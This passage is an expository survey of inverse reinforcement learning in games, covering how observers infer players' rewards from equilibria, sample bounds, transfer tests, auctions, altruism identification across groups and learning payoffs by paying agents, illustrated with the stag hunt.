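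The experiments used simulated agents that followed the learning model just described. With four agents and a randomly generated payoff rule, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that fitted a separate number to every entry of the payoff table. In games with road tolls or subsidies for public goods, a method that was given the form of the payoff rule did best, with almost no error, but DIML was competitive. With 40 to 300 agents, DIML's errors in payoff differences stayed very small, but its predictions of how the agents would behave with different learning parameters got worse as the number of agents grew.

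The method was much less reliable when An and Du gave it the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong noise level, and its predictions for new conditions were poor in every setting where they tested this. They did not test agents that learn in a completely different way, which is the more likely problem with people or a company's private bidding software. Nash equilibrium needs no learning model, and low regret assumes only a limit on how badly the players have done, so both are safer when the observer does not know how the players learn.

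An and Du also measured errors only in situations similar to those the learners had reached. If two hunters give up on stags after a few days, we have only those days' records for estimating what a shared stag is worth to them.

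## Would more data, or different data, settle the rewards?

More data from the same equilibrium gives the observer a better estimate of the players' policies, and so of the feasible reward set, but it doesn't make that set smaller. To narrow the set, the observer has to see the players in a different situation or know something about their rewards in advance.

### How long must the observer watch?

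Barbara and colleagues work out how many observations an observer needs to estimate the feasible set in a one-shot game. Two players, with $k$ actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, repeatedly play the same equilibrium, and the observer sees only their actions. The estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every payoff table in the estimated set differs from some table in the true set by at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry, and vice versa. The observer wants this accuracy with probability at least $1-\delta$.

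Without further assumptions, no number of observations is enough to settle the rewards. Suppose hunter 2 always hunts hare. If hunter 1 never hunts stag, its payoffs only have to satisfy $R(H,H)\ge R(S,H)$. If it hunts stag with a tiny probability $p$, it uses both actions, so its payoffs have to satisfy $R(H,H)=R(S,H)$. Payoffs of 1 for hare and −1 for stag belong to the first set, and the nearest payoffs in the second are 0 and 0. The sets are therefore a distance of 1 apart, however small $p$ is.

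However, the records are almost the same. If $p$ is one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that hunter 1 hunts only hare for 1,000 days. An observer who watches just long enough to rule out a probability of one in a million still can't rule out one in a billion.

The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that the players use each action either never or with at least some probability $p_{\min}$. The number of observations needed is then of order

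$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-p_{\min})\big)}+\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions are in use. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 300, because an action that a player takes 1% of the time has a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 observations. The second term is the number needed to estimate how often the players use those actions. These frequencies matter because each player's conditions average its payoffs over the other player's strategy. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the second term. The term grows with $k$, although each payoff table has $k^2$ entries, because the observer estimates only the strategies and derives the set from them.

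A simple method achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each player takes each action and keeps every payoff table that makes those frequencies an equilibrium. The rate is the same if the observer knows the game is zero-sum.

### Does it help if the players are only nearly optimal?

Barbara and colleagues also consider players who could each gain up to $\alpha$ by deviating. This slack makes rare actions less troublesome. Let $g_H=R(H,H)-R(S,H)$ be hunter 1's gain from matching a partner who hunts hare. If hunter 1 hunts stag with probability $p$, its behaviour is within $\alpha$ of optimal when

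$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-p}\le g_H\le\frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

If hunter 1 never hunts stag, the condition is $g_H\ge-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $p=0.05$, the gain $g_H$ has to lie between −0.21 and 4. If the observer knows that all payoffs lie between 0 and 4, as in the stag hunt, the gain can't exceed 4 anyway. The upper limit then rules out nothing, and the condition is almost the same as for a hunter who never hunts stag.

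The number of observations is now finite without any minimum probability, but for small $\varepsilon$ it is of order

$$\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\alpha}.$$

The new factor comes from actions that a player takes with a probability of about $\alpha$. The upper limit $\alpha/p$ is sensitive to small changes in such a probability, and the observer sees the action in only a fraction $\alpha$ of the records. With $\alpha=0.01$, the observer needs a hundred times as much data as the second term of the previous formula gives. Better players have a smaller $\alpha$, so the observer has to watch them for longer.

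When the players are perfectly optimal, an observer can also choose a positive $\alpha$ and estimate the larger set of payoffs under which the behaviour is nearly optimal. That set still contains the true payoffs, but it leaves more ambiguity about which they are.

None of these rates measures how close the observer is to the true payoffs. An observer who knows for certain that the players choose Hare–Hare still can't tell whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because both remain in the set.

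### The cost of learning the rules

In a Markov game, the observer may also have to learn where each joint action leads. For players at a pure Nash equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi's sample bound was proportional to the number of states times the number of joint actions. For two players at a quantal response equilibrium, where $A$ and $B$ are their action sets, the corresponding bound is of order

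$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^4}.$$

Without $\Delta_{\min}^4$, this bound is the two-player bound for pure Nash play. $\Delta_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability of every action in every state. The observer needs this limit because the reward formula for noisy players divides by these probabilities and takes their logarithms, which magnifies errors about rare actions.

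The extra factor $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ is about 680 for the hunters at a noise level of 1, who hunt stag 19.6% of the time, and nearly 80 trillion at the hare equilibrium with a noise level of 0.25. These are worst-case bounds, so an observer may need far less data in practice. The two bounds also guarantee different things, because for noisy players the error $\varepsilon$ refers to possible gains in the game with entropy bonuses, not the ordinary Nash gap.

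With five actions per player, two players have 25 joint actions and ten players have nearly 10 million. Most of the data is needed to learn the transition probabilities. The observer needs a simulator, or some other way to try every joint action in every state, including those the experts never take. Learning the policies of players who use pure strategies takes much less data, since the observer only needs to see each player act once in each state. An observer who already knows the rules of the game can avoid most of the data collection.

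Liao and colleagues assume that the features in their zero-sum games are known, which can make the payoffs unique. Their bound on the payoff error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but increases with $m^2+n^2$, where $m$ and $n$ are the players' numbers of actions. When the features make the payoffs unique, more data brings the observer closer to the true payoffs.

### What should a reward predict about new partners?

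The rewards inferred for Chicken failed Fu and colleagues' test of player-agnostic rationality. To pass it, an inferred reward $\hat R^i$ must satisfy, for every combination of policies $\pi^{-i}$ that the others might adopt,

$$\left|\max_{\pi^i}\hat R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\max_{\pi^i}R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\right|<\varepsilon.$$

The test covers partners the observer has never seen, but it compares only the best achievable returns, not the policies that achieve them. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability $q$ can get $4q$ from stag or $2+q$ from hare. Under the reversed payoffs that also fit the mixed equilibrium (3 for Stag–Stag, 4 for hare against stag, 2 for stag against hare and 0 for Hare–Hare), stag gives $2+q$ and hare gives $4q$. Both sets of payoffs give the same best return at every $q$, so the reversed payoffs pass the test with no error. But unless $q$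 is exactly 2/3, the best action under the reversed payoffs is the wrong one under the original payoffs.

The test can also reject harmless errors. For example, a bonus whenever the partner hunts hare changes a hunter's best return but not its best response.

A better measure would be how much a player loses by following the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single agent in different environments, by taking the best policy under the inferred reward and comparing its value under the true reward with the best value possible. In a game, each new set of partners gives a player a new environment. A hunter whose partner always hunts stag would choose hare under the reversed payoffs, and would lose 1 under the true ones.

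### Auctions

An observer who knows the form of the rewards may not need to see new partners. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder's payoff is therefore the item's value to that bidder minus its bid if it wins, and zero if it loses, so the observer only lacks that value.

Suppose a bidder who values an item at $v$ faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$, so the expected payoff is $(v-b)b$, which is highest at $b=v/2$. If the observer sees a bid of 0.40, the value must be 0.80. If a second rival of the same kind joins, a clone of the observed behaviour would still bid 0.40, but the observer can predict that the bidder will raise its bid to about 0.53, which maximises $(0.80-b)b^2$.

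Fu and colleagues tested this idea with four simulated bidders, whose values varied randomly with averages of 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. A higher bid made winning more likely but didn't guarantee it, which made the payoffs smooth enough for their algorithm. They inferred bidder 1's reward from this "train" auction. Then they lowered the other bidders' average values by 1 in a "transfer" auction and computed a new equilibrium. The table gives bidder 1's average payoff.

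| Bidder 1's strategy | Train | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, using the true values | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Cloning | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward inferred as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Reward inferred as a single average value | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The single-value method earned almost 99% of the oracle's payoff in the new auction, while the neural network earned 79%. The network did slightly worse than cloning, but cloning's results varied so much between runs that this difference means little.

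The neural network could represent the true payoffs, but it had to learn from the data how they depended on the other bids, and the data came from only one equilibrium. As in Chicken, many reward functions fitted that equilibrium but differed elsewhere. The single-value method had the auction's rules built in, so it could calculate the payoff against any set of bids.

Restricting the rewards helps only if the observed choices depend on the remaining unknown. If an observer knows every payoff in the stag hunt except the value of a shared stag, observing Hare–Hare provides no information about that value. The restriction also has to be correct. For example, a model with only a value per click would misrepresent any Bing advertisers who also cared about visibility.

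### Seeing several equilibria

Fu and colleagues suggest observing a second or third equilibrium as another way to resolve the ambiguity in Chicken. If the observer also sees the equilibrium with the roles reversed, they see how each driver responds to both of the other's actions, which rules out the inferred game in which driver 1 always prefers to swerve.

In the stag hunt, let $g_S=R(S,S)-R(H,S)$ be a hunter's gain from matching a partner who hunts stag, with $g_H$ as before. Each equilibrium gives every hunter one condition, but the conditions overlap:

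| Observed equilibria | Conditions on each hunter's gains |
|---|---|
| Hare–Hare | $g_H\ge0$ |
| Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare | $g_S\ge0$ and $g_H\ge0$ |
| Mixed | $2g_S=g_H$ |
| Mixed and either pure equilibrium | $2g_S=g_H\ge0$ |
| All three | $2g_S=g_H\ge0$ |

The two pure equilibria don't determine the relative size of the gains. The mixed equilibrium and one pure equilibrium together give as much information about the payoffs as all three. The mixed equilibrium gives one equation for each hunter's four unknown payoffs, which leaves three degrees of freedom. Two are amounts that depend only on the partner's action and so don't affect the hunter's choice, and the third is the scale of the gains.

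This kind of evidence may be hard to get, because a settled pair shows only one equilibrium and simple learners move away from the mixed one. The observer could watch other pairs, but would have to assume they have the same payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi leave the use of multiple equilibria to future work and acknowledge that it may be restrictive in practice.

Small measurement errors also become a serious problem when an observer combines several equilibria. Suppose two pairs of hunters both play the mixed equilibrium, but short records suggest that one pair hunts stag 60% of the time and the other 70%. The equations are

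$$0.6\,g_S=0.4\,g_H\quad\text{and}\quad 0.7\,g_S=0.3\,g_H,$$

and only $g_S=g_H=0$ satisfies both. An observer who insists on an exact fit must conclude that the hunters don't care what they hunt.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, instead minimise the players' total possible gain from deviating, as Goktas and colleagues do. If the observer fixes the scale by setting $g_H$ to 2, the two records taken separately give $g_S$ values of 1.33 and 0.86, and the total gain is smallest at 1.33. The true value is 1, so the estimate is too high but still describes a stag hunt. In a simulated network of competing firms, Feik and colleagues' method remained accurate when observations were noisy and inconsistent, while methods based on an older measure of fit gave degenerate estimates.

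### Moving agents between groups

The observer can also keep the agents the same and change who works with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis use this to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. They assume that agent $i$'s reward is

$$R^i(s,a)=r_i(s,a^i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(s,a^j),$$

where $r_i$ is its own intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism level, which is negative if it wants others to do badly. The agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, and an agent's altruism is the same towards everyone.

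A cook who passes an onion to a colleague might enjoy passing onions or might want the colleague to succeed. Data from one pair of cooks may fit both explanations. If the cook is altruistic, its behaviour should depend on what the colleague wants, so observing it with a colleague who has different aims would test the two explanations.

In their model, all agents play a quantal response equilibrium. By the main theorem, an observer who sees every agent in two groups whose transition probabilities differ enough can identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to an added constant. The required difference is a rank condition like the one for a noisy player who faces two opponents. For groups of $n$, $n+1$ agents are enough to form the necessary groups. For example, three chefs can form three pairs, with each chef in two of them.

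The result depends on the assumed form of the rewards. Because $r_j$ depends only on the state and agent $j$'s own action, an agent can help or harm others only by changing the states they reach, so altruism would have no effect on behaviour in a one-shot game. The other agents' intrinsic rewards must also vary. If they are constant, $\lambda_i$ multiplies a constant, and no change of group can reveal it.

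For the experiments, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed a Bayesian method that doesn't require the agents to be exactly at equilibrium. It first infers which policies are plausible given the recordings, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to softmax responses to one another.

They tested it in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs worked at a time. Chef 1 earned a reward for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for both. All three were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The observer had 1,000 recordings, either all from chefs 1 and 2 or divided among the three pairs. The researchers then replaced one of the first two chefs with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and an altruism level they chose, from −8 to 8. The table gives errors on a scale where random guessing has an expected error of 1.

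| Method | Altruism | Intrinsic rewards | Remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

The last column is the difference between the remaining chef's performance with the artificial partner and its performance with a partner that used the true rewards. Recordings of three pairs reduced this difference by more than 90%. The total number of recordings was the same, so the improvement came from their variety.

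When the rewards were inferred by MAMQL, Haynam and colleagues' method, making the artificial partner more altruistic did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, since a partner can't help a chef if it is wrong about what the chef wants.

In a separate test on random three-player games, using data from several groups instead of one reduced the Bayesian method's altruism error from 0.352 to 0.024. The error of a simpler method, which assumed an exact quantal response equilibrium, fell only from 0.059 to 0.040. The simulated agents did play such an equilibrium, so the simpler method could already learn a lot from a single group. With a fixed number of recordings, however, adding groups left fewer recordings of each.

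An observer who controls the groups could choose the most informative ones. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave how to do this to future work, but Villin and colleagues have studied the corresponding choice for a single agent. Their method first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the error across the available environments is roughly proportional to $1/n$, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. Some parts of a reward have no effect on behaviour in any available environment, and no amount of data from those environments will reveal them.

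### Paying the players

An observer who can pay the players can learn almost the whole payoff table. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume only that the players learn with low regret, so they need not be in equilibrium. The observer knows the available actions, can send each player a signal and can add a payment to any action.

In the stag hunt, the observer could proceed as follows:

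1. Pay hunter 2 enough to hunt stag when signalled to do so.
2. Offer hunter 1 payments for both actions. After each round, lower the payment for the action it favoured and raise the payment for the other.
3. Average the payments over many rounds. The average payment for hare will exceed the one for stag by about 1, because that is the bonus that makes hunter 1 indifferent when its partner hunts stag.
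4. Repeat with hunter 2 hunting hare. The average payment for stag will now exceed the one for hare by about 2.
5. Swap the hunters' roles.

The observer can work out both gains from matching, in known units, from the payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the observer would have to pay extra for stag in step 3 as well, so the method distinguishes the two games even if the hunters would always choose hare without payments. The only remaining unknowns are the harmless amounts that depend solely on the partner's action.

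The signals matter because a learner's behaviour depends on its past payoffs. Someone who simply raised the payment for hare until hunter 1 switched might get the wrong answer, since the hunter could still be responding to earlier payments. A new signal marks a new situation, and Zhang and colleagues assume players have low regret in each one.

The number of rounds needed for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is polynomial in the number of joint actions, $M$, and proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $n$ players there are $nM$ payoffs to learn, so the number of rounds can't be much less than $nM$. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions and 10,240 payoffs. The total payments grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the method is practical only for small games or observers with large budgets.

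### Which data are enough?

The answer depends on what the observer wants to do with the rewards.

| Purpose | What the observer needs to know | Data that can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the observed play | Any feasible reward | One equilibrium |
| Predict the same group in the same game | The players' policies | A long record of one equilibrium |
| Predict the same group after a small change in payoffs | The size of the relevant gains | Payments, noisy play with a known noise level, or a known reward formula |
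| Predict a player's response to a new partner | Its gains for every action the partner might take | Several partners or equilibria, payments, or a known reward formula |
| Predict what a new group will do | Every player's gains, and which equilibrium they will reach | The data above, and evidence about how the players learn |

In the first case, any feasible reward is consistent with the behaviour, but the observer can't claim it is the players' actual reason. In the second, the observer doesn't need rewards, because a group that stays at its equilibrium will keep doing the same thing.

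The effect of a small change in payoffs is harder to predict. Suppose the hunters at Hare–Hare are charged 1 for hunting hare. They will keep hunting hare, because each gains 2 by matching a partner who hunts hare, which is more than the charge. The observer of Hare–Hare knows only that this gain isn't negative. It could be 0.5, and then each hunter would prefer to switch.

For a new partner, we can count the observations needed. Suppose a player in a one-shot game follows the softmax rule with a known noise level. Each partner strategy gives one equation for the difference between two of the player's actions, and that difference has a separate value for each partner action. The observer therefore needs to see as many different partner strategies as the partner has actions, and none of them can be a weighted combination of the others. Two are enough for the hunters. At a noise level of 1,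 a hunter goes after stags 67% of the time if the partner does so 90% of the time, and 20% of the time if the partner does so 20% of the time. The two equations are

$$0.9\,g_S-0.1\,g_H=0.7\quad\text{and}\quad0.2\,g_S-0.8\,g_H=-1.4,$$

which give the true gains, 1 and 2. With five actions per player, the observer would need five partner strategies.

Even perfect knowledge of the rewards may not be enough to predict how a new group will behave, because groups with identical payoffs can settle on different equilibria, as they did in the median-effort experiment.
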